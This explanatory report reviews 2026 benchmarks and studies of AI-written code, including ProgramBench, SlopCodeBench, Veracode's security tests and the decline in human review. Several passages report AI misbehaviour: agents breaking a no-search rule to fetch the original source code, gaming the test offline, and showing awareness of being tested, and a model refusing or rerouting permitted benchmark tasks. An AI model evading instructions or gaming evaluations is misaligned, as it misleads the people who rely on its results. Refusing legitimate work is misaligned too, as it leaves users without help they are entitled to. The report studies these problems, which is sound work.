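The people who maintain a project also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features alone. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.) The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

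METR also included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time, so some rejections reflect taste or changing standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests.

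Many patches were rejected for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't match the project, rather than for faulty behavior. Others were rejected because they broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did, and the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality.

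METR cautions that the models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. It thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The tasks were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines, compared with 107 in SWE-Bench Pro. The review was lenient in one respect, because the maintainers ignored their usual requirement that a patch include new tests.

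A similar gap appeared in newer models when the task was to reorganize code without changing what it does. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated such work using tests and quality requirements written by engineers. On the tests alone, every model in the main comparison would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. The share that met the essential quality requirements was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Typical faults were failing to merge duplicated code and failing to delete old definitions. A language model judged quality, so individual verdicts may be wrong. But tests of what a program does usually miss these faults, because leftover code usually has no effect until someone has to change it.

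## Rebuilding whole programs from scratch

An agent that rebuilds a program has to write thousands of lines of code and decide how to arrange them, with no existing code to imitate. In repair work, by contrast, the agent starts with a working project and usually has to change only a small part of it. ProgramBench tests rebuilding on 200 real programs. None of the first nine models tested, in May 2026, completely rebuilt any of them, but later models have come much closer.

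### How ProgramBench works

The agent receives an executable (the finished file that a computer runs) and its documentation. It has to write source code and a script that turns the code into a new executable with the same behavior as the original. It may use any programming language and design. It can run the original any number of times, but it can't look inside the file or access the internet.

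The tests compare only what the two programs do. For a tool that searches files, a test might run one search with one option and check that the rebuild prints the same lines as the original. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests with access to the original source code, and Yang and colleagues discarded any that the original program didn't pass reliably. The agents attempting the rebuild never see the tests.

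The programs come from open-source projects, nearly all written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The smallest has 212 lines of code, the median is 8,635, and the largest has 2.7 million. The programs have 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per program. Models did best on small command-line tools such as fzf, which searches lists. The hardest programs include the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

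Yang and colleagues didn't test people. They guess that an average program would take a person or a team days, perhaps weeks or months. The agents had at most six hours, so a low score doesn't show that a model is worse than a programmer given the same time.

### Nearly right and completely right

ProgramBench's main score counts a program as rebuilt only if the new version passes every test. A second score counts rebuilds that pass at least 95% of the tests, so with 770 tests, a rebuild can fail 38 and still count.

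Those 38 failures could come from one fault or from many. The first program that any model fully rebuilt was cmatrix, which displays an animation in a text window. Claude Opus 4.7 also attempted it and failed 19 tests. According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, two small logic bugs caused all 19 failures. One bug made color names case-sensitive, so the rebuild could reject a name that the original accepted.

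One bug can make many tests fail, so a complete rebuild is more likely than the formula for compounding error implies. Fixing one bug may also move a program from just below the 95% level to a perfect score.

Yang and colleagues warn that the percentage of tests passed is also a poor guide to how much of a program works. An obscure option may have dozens of tests while a vital one has only a few. A bug in color names is harmless in an animation, but a database is useless if it fails even one test because it sometimes loses a record.

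### Scores since May 2026

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the 95% level on 3.0% of the programs (six programs), Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach it on any program.

About a week after the release, Lieret (2026), one of the researchers behind the test, announced that GPT-5.5 had completely rebuilt cmatrix twice, once in C and once in Python, with a different reasoning setting each time. According to BestHub's report, GPT-5.5 also reached the 95% level on 26 programs.

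The latest figures come from other websites' copies of two leaderboards: ProgramBench's own and one from Vals AI, which runs the test separately.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Leaderboard | At least 95% of tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | Claude Opus 4.7 | ProgramBench | 3.0% | 0% |
| Mid-May | GPT-5.5 | ProgramBench | 13% | 0.5% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Vals AI | not given | 7% |
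| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProgramBench | 70.5% | not given |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Vals AI | not given | 19% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 also appears on Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), where it was the third-best score among 66 models.

Scores in both columns rose steeply within six months. But the 70.5% and the 19% come from different models and test setups, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often a nearly correct program is also fully correct. GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table with successes on both measures. It nearly rebuilt 26 programs and fully rebuilt one, a ratio that is probably out of date. The setup can also make a large difference. Mercor, a company with its own version of 100 tasks, lists a highest score of 4.3%.

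It also isn't always clear which model earned a score. In June 2026, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside testers found that Claude Fable 5 refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench this happened every time. Anthropic's safeguards may have mistaken the task for an attempt to break into software, since both involve probing a program to learn how it works. If the safeguards still intervened in later versions, the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 would understate what those models can do.

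In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview recorded soon after the release, lead researcher John Yang guessed that within a year to a year and a half, a model would fully rebuild 80% of the programs. Yang expected the last 20% to take longer, because programs such as FFmpeg are far larger than the rest.

### Are the tests fair?

A critique titled *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some tests check behavior that an agent has no reasonable way to discover. Its example is seqtk, a tool for analyzing biological sequences, whose tests use two commands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. An agent could find those commands only by guessing their names.

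This contradicts Yang and colleagues, who checked all 200 programs and reported no tests of undocumented options or commands. The critique names a specific program and commands, so the check probably missed at least one case. How many others it missed is unknown. A few tests of undocumented commands among several hundred would hardly change whether a rebuild reaches 95%, but even one would make a perfect score nearly impossible.

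As with the flawed repair tasks, a model that remembers the original source code could still pass such a test.

One reader of the critique objected that the original program fails about 10% of the tests in one set, but those tests don't count towards the score. More usefully, that reader and others asked how well people would do. If skilled programmers also scored zero in six hours, the first results would be poor evidence of weaknesses in the models.

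The tests can also be too lenient. Yang and colleagues measured line coverage, the share of the original program's lines of code that the tests run. It averaged 79.7% for a sample of 100 programs, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Coverage was lower for some large programs. FFmpeg's was 46.7%, so a rebuild could pass every test while lacking much of what FFmpeg does. A rebuild could also pass while being hundreds of times slower than the original, because the tests don't measure speed or memory use.

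### Agents that stop too early

The first agents rarely ran out of time. In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent decided its program was finished and submitted it, but none of those programs was fully correct. The agents had the original program, so in principle they could have found every fault by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the results.

The models varied widely in how much they explored the original program. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and 33 cents per program, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and about $27. GPT-5.4 typically examined the original at the start and then wrote nearly all of its code at once. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. The Claude models alternated between examining the original and writing code.

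More effort didn't reliably bring a better result. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about a seventh of the cost. But thorough exploration seems to have helped GPT-5.5 rebuild cmatrix. According to BestHub, the model ran 27 checks on the original's command-line behavior, then wrote a single Python file that passed every test.

Yang said in the interview that ProgramBench therefore tests curiosity as well as programming. FFmpeg, for example, handles many audio and video formats. An agent that never tries a particular format can't reproduce how FFmpeg handles it, however well the agent programs.

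Rebuilding a program is harder for an agent than repairing a fault, where a bug report describes what is wrong. In a rebuild, nothing draws attention to an option the agent hasn't tried, and the program can appear to work perfectly in every case the agent thought of.

### Short programs in a few files

The successful rebuilds were typically shorter than the originals and had fewer files. Yang and colleagues compared the human-written originals with 207 rebuilds that had passed at least 75% of the tests. The median rebuild had 1,173 lines in 3 files, and the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files.

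The models also divided their code into far fewer functions, which are named blocks that each do one job. GPT-5.4 wrote about a tenth as many as the original developers, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 29% as many. The models' functions were longer than the developers', by 8% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Shorter code isn't necessarily worse. Some originals contain features that the tests don't cover, support for old computers, or code that nobody has needed for years, all of which a rebuild can leave out. Missing functions may also explain part of the difference, since these rebuilds could fail up to a quarter of the tests.

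The layout is a clearer problem, because a program in one or two long files is harder for several people to work on, and a change to one part is more likely to affect another. This layout doesn't lower a ProgramBench score. Yang said in the interview that a model might reach 80% by writing everything as single Python files, and that people should ask for more than that.

### Do the models already know these programs?

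The code of all 200 programs is public. The median project is almost eight years old, and even the least popular has 202 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). Most of the source code was therefore probably in the models' training data, so rebuilding SQLite might depend more on recalling its code than on solving a new problem.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models were copying remembered code by requiring them to use a different programming language from the original. A model that was copying would have to translate the code, which should make the task harder. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 scored noticeably lower, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores hardly changed.

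The improvement probably came from the choice of language. The models used Python in 36% of runs without the rule and 51% with it, and some models may write better Python than Rust or C. This makes the experiment hard to interpret, because a benefit from switching to Python could hide a loss from being unable to copy. The drop for the two Claude models is consistent with recall, but they may just have been better at the languages they had to give up.

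The rebuilds had far fewer files and functions than the originals. This is some evidence against word-for-word copying, because a model reciting the original would be expected to reproduce both. A model can still have learned about a program without having memorized its code. For example, it may have learned what SQLite's commands do and how databases usually store records, both of which many books and web pages explain.

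Many agents looked up the answer when they had internet access. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with access but told the models not to search for the source code. A panel of nine AI judges flagged violations in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 1% of GPT-5 mini's. In most of the flagged runs, the agent had found the original code, for instance by downloading the project through a package manager, a tool that installs software.

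The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code of third-party libraries that the original program also used. Five judges called this a violation and four did not. Yang and colleagues blocked internet access altogether because they couldn't reliably determine what was cheating.

Snorkel AI (2026) mentioned in July that the ProgramBench team had since found agents gaming the test even without internet access. Snorkel AI also used 50 repair and feature tasks of its own to measure how often models showed signs of knowing they were being tested. Claude Fable 5 did so in 49.0% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.7% and GPT-5.5 in 2.0%. These signs tended to appear when an agent was looking for an existing solution. It is unclear how much this affects the latest ProgramBench scores.

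Rebuilding a famous program is only partly unfamiliar work. The individual parts are common, and models have learned roughly what the program should do, but its size and the need to match every detail are unusual. A company rebuilding a private program of the same size should expect lower success rates than ProgramBench reports, because the model would have no prior information about that program.

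Someone rebuilding a program can settle any question about what the rebuild should do by checking the original, whereas someone designing a new product has to make those decisions. But a new product doesn't have to match the quirks of an old one.

### A C compiler built by 16 agents

ProgramBench's first agents worked alone and cost a few dollars per program. An experiment from February 2026 used far more time and money. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code in the programming language C into instructions that a processor can carry out.

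The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. It cost just under $20,000, about 5,000 times the average cost of a ProgramBench task with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents had no internet access. Each one chose a task, marked it as taken so that no other agent would start on it, and added its changes to the shared code when it finished. Carlini spent a lot of time on the tests and tools around the agents but didn't write the compiler's code.

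The finished compiler was 100,000 lines of Rust and could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It could also build SQLite, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test collections for compilers.

Those successes didn't make it a replacement for an established compiler. Carlini lists several problems:

- It could build many projects but not all of them.
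- Its assembler and linker, which produce the final executable, were still buggy, so the demonstration used the ones from GCC, a widely used compiler.
- Its output ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of its own optimizations on and all of GCC's off.
- It couldn't produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The code came to over 60 kilobytes, and the limit was 32, so the compiler called GCC for that stage.

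ProgramBench's rules would forbid the last of these workarounds, since a rebuild may not hand its work to an existing tool.

Near the end of the project, the agents began to break working features whenever they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting code that broke existing features. This helped, but attempts to fix the remaining limitations still often broke something else. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

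The agents depended heavily on being able to locate a fault, as their work on Linux shows. At first, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve a file the new compiler had compiled. Repeating this with different files let each agent work on a different bug.

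Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the Swift language, reviewed the code independently. In a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, Lattner calls it "a competent textbook implementation" and compares it to the work of a strong team of undergraduates. That fits the idea that the parts were familiar, since compilers are a standard subject in computer science and the models had certainly read about them and probably seen the code of several. Even so, writing a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux was well beyond earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

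A compiler that passes 99% of its tests can still be risky to use. If it translates an instruction wrongly, the fault appears in someone else's program, whose source code looks correct. Carlini, who used to test companies' security for a living, was uneasy about programmers releasing software that nobody had personally checked.

### Extending the same code

Most programs change after their first version, so a developer has to add features without breaking old ones. SlopCodeBench tests this by having agents extend a program in stages, called checkpoints. An agent might first write a tool that totals a list of expenses, then add other currencies, then add monthly budgets. The agent's earlier design makes each later stage easier or harder. The benchmark's first full version has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints.

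Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives three scores for each model. The most lenient counts a checkpoint as solved if the core tests pass. The next requires all tests of the new features to pass, and the strictest also requires everything from earlier checkpoints to keep working.

| Model and reasoning effort | Core tests | All new tests | New and earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
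| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 66.3% | 29.1% | 14.8% |

The same runs show the gap between nearly and fully correct programs. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra got the core of the new feature right at 136 checkpoints, every new detail right at 62, and everything, including features from earlier stages, right at 32. So something from an earlier stage was broken at about half of the checkpoints where the new features worked completely.

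If an agent gets a detail wrong at the first checkpoint and never corrects it, every later checkpoint in that problem fails the strictest score, even if the agent makes no new mistakes. This is harsh, but a user would also have to live with the fault until someone noticed it.

The first checkpoint of each problem has no earlier features to break. These 36 checkpoints outnumber the 32 that GPT-6 Astra solved by the strictest score, so it may have solved few of the later ones. The leaderboard's overall percentages don't show how many successes came at each stage.

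More reasoning improved correctness only a little. Moving GPT-6 Astra from medium to extra-high effort raised the cost per checkpoint from $1.33 to $3.87 and the number of fully correct checkpoints from 29 to 32. The extra effort had a clearer effect on the code's tidiness, lowering the leaderboard's measure of bloat from 0.70 to 0.56 and its measure of wordiness from 0.23 to 0.16. Tidier code should be easier to extend, though it brought little gain in correctness over these few stages.

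## How often generated code has serious bugs

A serious bug is a fault that crashes a program, makes it give wrong results or opens a security hole. Figures published in 2026 for how often AI-generated code contains such bugs range from less than one vulnerability per 1,000 lines to more than a third of all outputs. Both can be correct because they measure different things.

Suppose an agent writes a web application with 3,000 lines and 100 functions, and three of the functions each have one security hole. That is one hole per 1,000 lines, a 3% failure rate for functions, and a 100% failure rate for applications.

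The rate of serious bugs also depends on the task. A program that adds up expenses has fewer opportunities for security holes than one that stores passwords. Strict scoring also raises the measured rate, as in Snorkel AI's test of programs that grow in stages. An agent that can run its code before handing it over may fix the bugs that appear as soon as the code runs.

### 86,726 programs that had already failed

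*Unreliable in Practice* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), one of the largest studies of faulty AI code, analyzed 86,726 programs that seven language models had written in C, C++, Java and Rust. All of them had failed, 52,669 because they didn't compile and 34,057 because they stopped with an error while running. The researchers left out programs that worked, and also those that ran but gave wrong answers or took too long, so the total doesn't show how often generated code has bugs.

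The study is useful for identifying common errors. The models attempted 1,651 programming contest problems without tools. The table gives the most common error of each kind when the models received a plain prompt.

| Language | Main reason for not compiling | Main error while running |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | Missing import, 56.6% | Out of bounds, 60.0% |
| C | Missing import, 35.5% | Out of bounds, 51.1% |
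| Java | Mismatched types, 43.0% | Out of bounds, 45.5% |
| Rust | Mismatched types, 43.4% | Number too large, 44.0% |

A missing import means the program uses a ready-made component without the line of code that loads it. An out-of-bounds error occurs when a program tries to access, say, the eleventh item in a list of ten.

The bottom right cell shows how the choice of language affects which bugs can be counted. When a calculation produces a number too large to store, Rust stops the program if its overflow checks are on, while programs in C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number. This collection would therefore include the mistake if the model had written it in Rust, but often not in C.

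In the study, each model wrote five solutions to each problem in each language, which came to 8,255 C++ programs per model with the plain prompt. The researchers found 102 compilation errors in the C++ programs by gpt-oss-120b, so at most about 1.2% of its first attempts failed to compile. The same calculation gives at most about 4% for GPT-4.1-mini and 30% for Qwen2.5-14B. These are upper limits because one program can contain several errors, and they don't count programs that compiled but gave a wrong answer.

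The mix of errors changed as problems got harder. Out-of-bounds errors rose from 36% of runtime errors on the easiest problems to 48% on the hardest, while missing imports fell from 39% to 26% of compilation errors. An error type's share can fall just because other errors have become more common. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which tested six of the seven models, found that overall correctness fell sharply as problems got harder.

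The models also had up to two chances to correct a failed program after seeing the error. They often removed the error, but the program still didn't pass all its tests. This happened in 68% of corrections for missing imports, one of the simplest mistakes to repair, and only 12% produced a program that passed every test. For each common runtime error, fewer than 10% of corrections produced a program that passed every test.

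Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the models aren't reliable enough to write code unsupervised. The conclusion is reasonable for the models they tested, but they acknowledge that they didn't test the newest ones. Simple errors may already be much rarer in newer models. The most recent model in the study, gpt-oss-120b, omitted an import only once in all its C++ programs.

### Veracode's security test

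Veracode (2026), a company that sells software for finding security flaws, tested 18 models in October. Nearly all the code they wrote was syntactically valid, but Veracode judged 38% of their outputs vulnerable, down from 44% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did best, writing safe code in 73% of tasks, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did worst, writing safe code in 44%.

Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four kinds of flaw. Each task is a single function with a gap and a comment describing the missing code. Each gap can be filled safely or unsafely, and the instructions don't mention security. Veracode's scanner then checks the completed function for the flaw.

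In one task, the model must write a function that fetches the database record matching a user's ID. If the function pastes the ID into the database command as text, an attacker may be able to enter part of a command in place of an ID. The function can prevent this by sending the ID separately, so that the database never treats it as a command.

The 38% is therefore a failure rate on tasks chosen because they invite a flaw, and many functions in a real program don't invite one. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) notes that the models also worked without tools or human review. The test doesn't check whether the code does its job, so a function that never contacts the database would count as safe. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found that this almost never happened.

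Veracode sells code scanners, which is relevant to how it presents the results. It argues that a mid-range model combined with its scanner is more accurate than the best model with no checks. That may be true, but this test can't establish it, because Veracode used the same scanner to judge which code is safe.

Progress since 2025 is also smaller than Veracode implies. It calls 73% a record and 68% the previous high, but in November 2025 Veracode (2025) announced that GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% on the same kind of test. On 80 tasks, a one-point difference is less than one task. The average has improved more than the best score, though the July and October averages cover different lists of models.

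Scores vary far more between kinds of flaw than between models. The July figures in the table come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Safe in July | Safe in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break the protection on data | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | Change a database command | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 15% | 18% |
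| Log injection | Forge entries in a program's records | 12% | 13% |

These percentages must cover more than the 18 models in the October ranking. With equal numbers of tasks for each flaw, the October column averages about 51%, while the 18 models average 62%. The leading models must do much better on the two difficult flaws than the percentages in the table. If the test still has 80 tasks, a model that scored 73% passed about 58. Even if it passed all 40 tasks on cryptography and SQL injection, it must have passed about 18 of the other 40.

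### Known patterns and traced data

Veracode attributes most of the October gain to cross-site scripting, which it calls the easiest of these flaws to fix by recognizing a pattern. The following Python function builds part of a web page:

```python
def greeting(name):
    return "<p>Hello, " + name + "</p>"
```

If a user enters code as a name, the browser of anyone who views a page displaying that name may run it. The usual fix is to write `html.escape(name)` instead of `name`, which turns the special characters into harmless text. A model can learn to do this wherever a program inserts a value into a web page.

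Log injection can involve more than one function:

```python
def sign_in(form):
    if not password_correct(form):
        record_failure(form["user"])

def record_failure(user):
    log.write("Failed login: " + user + "\n")
```

An attacker can submit a username consisting of `anna`, a line break and `Successful login: admin`. The log will then contain a second line reporting a login that never happened. The code inside `record_failure` doesn't show whether the name came straight from a web form, or whether another part of the program might already have removed any line breaks. To find out, a model has to trace the value back to `sign_in`, which in a large program may mean following it through many functions.

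The contrast between the two flaws is less clear than Veracode now presents it. In 2025, its researchers explained both by saying that the model has to know which values come from users. That knowledge matters for `greeting` too, because escaping a name that another function has already escaped can put stray symbols on the page. And a programmer could avoid log injection without tracing where values come from, by removing line breaks from every value before logging it.

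The 2025 explanation fits the scores better. Models do well on SQL injection and cryptography, where the same choice is safe regardless of the data's origin. They do badly on the two flaws where the safe choice depends on that origin. The model sees only one function in each task, so the low scores partly reflect missing information. They don't measure how well an agent would trace the data if it could read the whole program.

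Reasoning seems to help somewhat. In July, reasoning models averaged 56% and other models 51%. Veracode suggests that the extra steps work like an internal code review, but reasoning models may differ from the others in many ways.

### Common code can teach bad habits

Models fail at easy exercises in Brainfuck, at least when they have to write it directly, but they also often write code with security flaws in languages they know well. Only 31% of the code they wrote for Veracode's tasks in Java, one of the most widely used languages, was safe, compared with 57% for JavaScript, 60% for C# and 64% for Python.

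Veracode hypothesizes that a lot of public Java code was written before programmers recognized SQL injection as a danger, so models trained on that code would learn the unsafe method as a normal way to write Java. If this is right, a safe answer can be out of distribution even in a very common language, and a model may fail because it has learned its training data well. Veracode can't test this directly because it doesn't have access to the training data.

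Rust accounted for 23,416 of the programs that didn't compile in Nogueira and colleagues' collection, more than three times as many as Java, although the models attempted the same problems in both languages. *PROBE* found that the smaller models had particular trouble with Rust, which is rarer in training data. But Rust's compiler is also unusually strict and rejects programs whose equivalents would compile in C.

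### Attacks on complete applications

A test of whole applications is closer to what users care about. *BaxBench* (2025) asks a model to write the back end of a web application, the part that runs on a server. It combines 28 specifications with 14 frameworks (toolkits for building applications) in six languages to make 392 tasks. The test software starts each application, checks that it works, and then attacks it. It also searches the application's files for unencrypted passwords and other secrets.

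*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) contains results from October 2026. One run called a model directly, and in two others an agent used the Python frameworks FastAPI and Flask. The model worked with no security guidance, with a reminder written to match the attacks in the test, or with security requirements from a structured database. The table shows how many of the working applications resisted every attack.

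| Run | No guidance | Matching reminder | Requirements database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 17 of 26 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 27 |
| Agent with FastAPI | 16 of 23 | 15 of 18 | 20 of 22 |
| Agent with Flask | 18 of 24 | 16 of 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Total | 51 of 73 | 49 of 58 | 58 of 67 |

Without guidance, 30% of the working applications had a security hole that one of the attacks could exploit. The true share may be higher, because an application that withstands these attacks may still be open to others.

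The reminder raised the share of working applications that resisted attack from 70% to 84%, but it left fewer working applications. If each condition had the same number of tasks, the number of applications that both worked and resisted attack barely changed, going from 51 to 49. The requirements database did better overall, although it didn't help in the Flask run. All these numbers are small.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on BaxBench. In its method, a model identifies the likely risks before writing the code. This improved the balance between function and security, but slightly fewer applications worked.

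The 30% in BaxBench is a rate for whole applications, so it is not directly comparable to Veracode's 38%, which is a rate for single functions. If each application had four places as risky as a Veracode task, and a model got each one wrong 38% of the time independently, about 85% of applications would have at least one vulnerability. BaxBench's lower figure suggests that ordinary applications contain fewer such places, that its attacks miss some flaws, or that the model was better than Veracode's average.

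### Comparisons with human-written code

A failure rate for AI code is hard to judge without a comparable rate for human programmers. Veracode's reports compare models only with one another, so they don't show how many of the 80 functions a typical programmer would complete safely.

Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure coding, reported in November 2026 that code from more than 30 models had between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. The models had built over 15,000 applications, totaling 41.3 million lines. For comparison, the company cites a separate Stanford University study that found about 0.08 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in changes written without AI.

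The AI figures are between three and 46 times the human figure, but they are not directly comparable. The human figure comes from changes to software projects, while the AI figures come from whole applications that the company had models build for a test. A small change may involve nothing sensitive, but a new web application is likely to need a login, a database and forms. The two studies may also have counted vulnerabilities differently. A fair comparison would have people and models build the same applications, with both checked for flaws in the same way.

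Secure Code Warrior's results also differ from Veracode's on which models are safer. Veracode puts Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Luna, by 73% to 66%. On Secure Code Warrior's risk score, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 43.6 and GPT-6 Luna 19.4. Fifteen models came first or tied for first in at least one of the 11 frameworks Secure Code Warrior tested. A model's rank on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another.

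Detailed security rules reduced the measured risk by an average of 54% for the better half of the models and 34% for the worse half, while vague instructions had little effect. Secure Code Warrior supplied some of those rules, so it has an interest in this result too.

The best-known older figure is that about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, contained vulnerabilities. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), a review that now covers 126 studies, cites this figure. The Copilot study and Veracode used different tasks, so the similarity to Veracode's 38% doesn't mean that nothing has improved. The Copilot study also used situations with obvious security implications, so its rate doesn't apply to code in general.

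Another approach is to start with known bugs and estimate how many are in AI-written code. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, using software that estimates whether a model wrote a piece of code. The software classified the code as AI-written for 10.79% of the bugs from a US government vulnerability database and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, an automated bug-finding service.

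Neither the total of 86,726 nor these percentages show how often AI-written code has bugs, because that also depends on how much of the code models wrote. Being responsible for 10.79% of the bugs would make their code worse than average if they had written 5% of the code, but much better than average if they had written 30%. The detector's reliability is also in doubt, because it found less and less AI-written code between 2021 and 2025, a period when Google and Microsoft reported that AI was writing a fifth or more of their new code. One explanation is that the detector can't recognize code written by newer models.

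### A company that doubled its output

Records from real work avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but they contain only the faults that somebody noticed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

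The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. If the extra code had been much worse, developers might have had to undo more of it, so the decline is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The company still had to revert more changes. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests. The risk per change hadn't risen by this measure.

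AI-labelled pull requests were six to seven percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts seldom carried the AI label. The comparison doesn't show whether people undid AI-written changes less often than other changes.

Reverts are also an incomplete record of serious bugs. Developers won't revert a change because of a bug they haven't found, and a security hole may not affect ordinary users until someone exploits it. Developers can also fix a bug with a new change instead of reverting the original. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones, because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

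The researchers checked what developers did in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. Developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature. The researchers call this test coarse because it didn't track which files each change affected.

The company may not be typical either. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and the gains were concentrated in its many recently started projects. In projects begun before 2022, output rose by only about 12% with AI adoption, which could be due to chance.

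### How often people check

Surveys find widespread distrust of AI code. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools. More distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%), according to Gao and colleagues. But people who distrust the code don't necessarily check it, and the records of what they do are less reassuring.

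At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Pull requests roughly tripled in about the same period, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share reviewed with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

The average reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before. Late in the period, the company began to accept some changes with only an automated reviewer's approval. Compared with other changes of the same size by the same developer, AI-authored changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. So the decline in review appears to come from the volume of code, and it affected human-written changes too.

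Public projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects from 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organizations. Through June 2026, about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower.

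Human reviewers also left 64% fewer comments per 1,000 lines than in early 2024 on changes made with AI, and 54% fewer on other changes. Some of the drop may be because changes included more code that needs no comment, such as generated tests. The study could detect AI use only when it left a trace, so some of the other changes probably contained AI-written code too.

Automated reviewers have filled part of the gap. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests these tools examined rose from 19% to about 84%. Researchers have only begun to measure how many serious bugs such tools catch. An AI reviewer may also miss the faults that an AI author tends to introduce, especially if both rely on similar models. The company's stable revert rate doesn't rule this out, because a fault that both miss leads to a revert only after someone else finds it.

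## New theorems and algorithms

Open problems in mathematics are a strong test of whether a model can go beyond its training data, because no published text contains the solution. Proofs are also easier to verify than generated code, because a computer can check every step, while models write code faster than people can review it. In autumn 2026, AI models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 20 November, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and others soon confirmed that it passed a computer check, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

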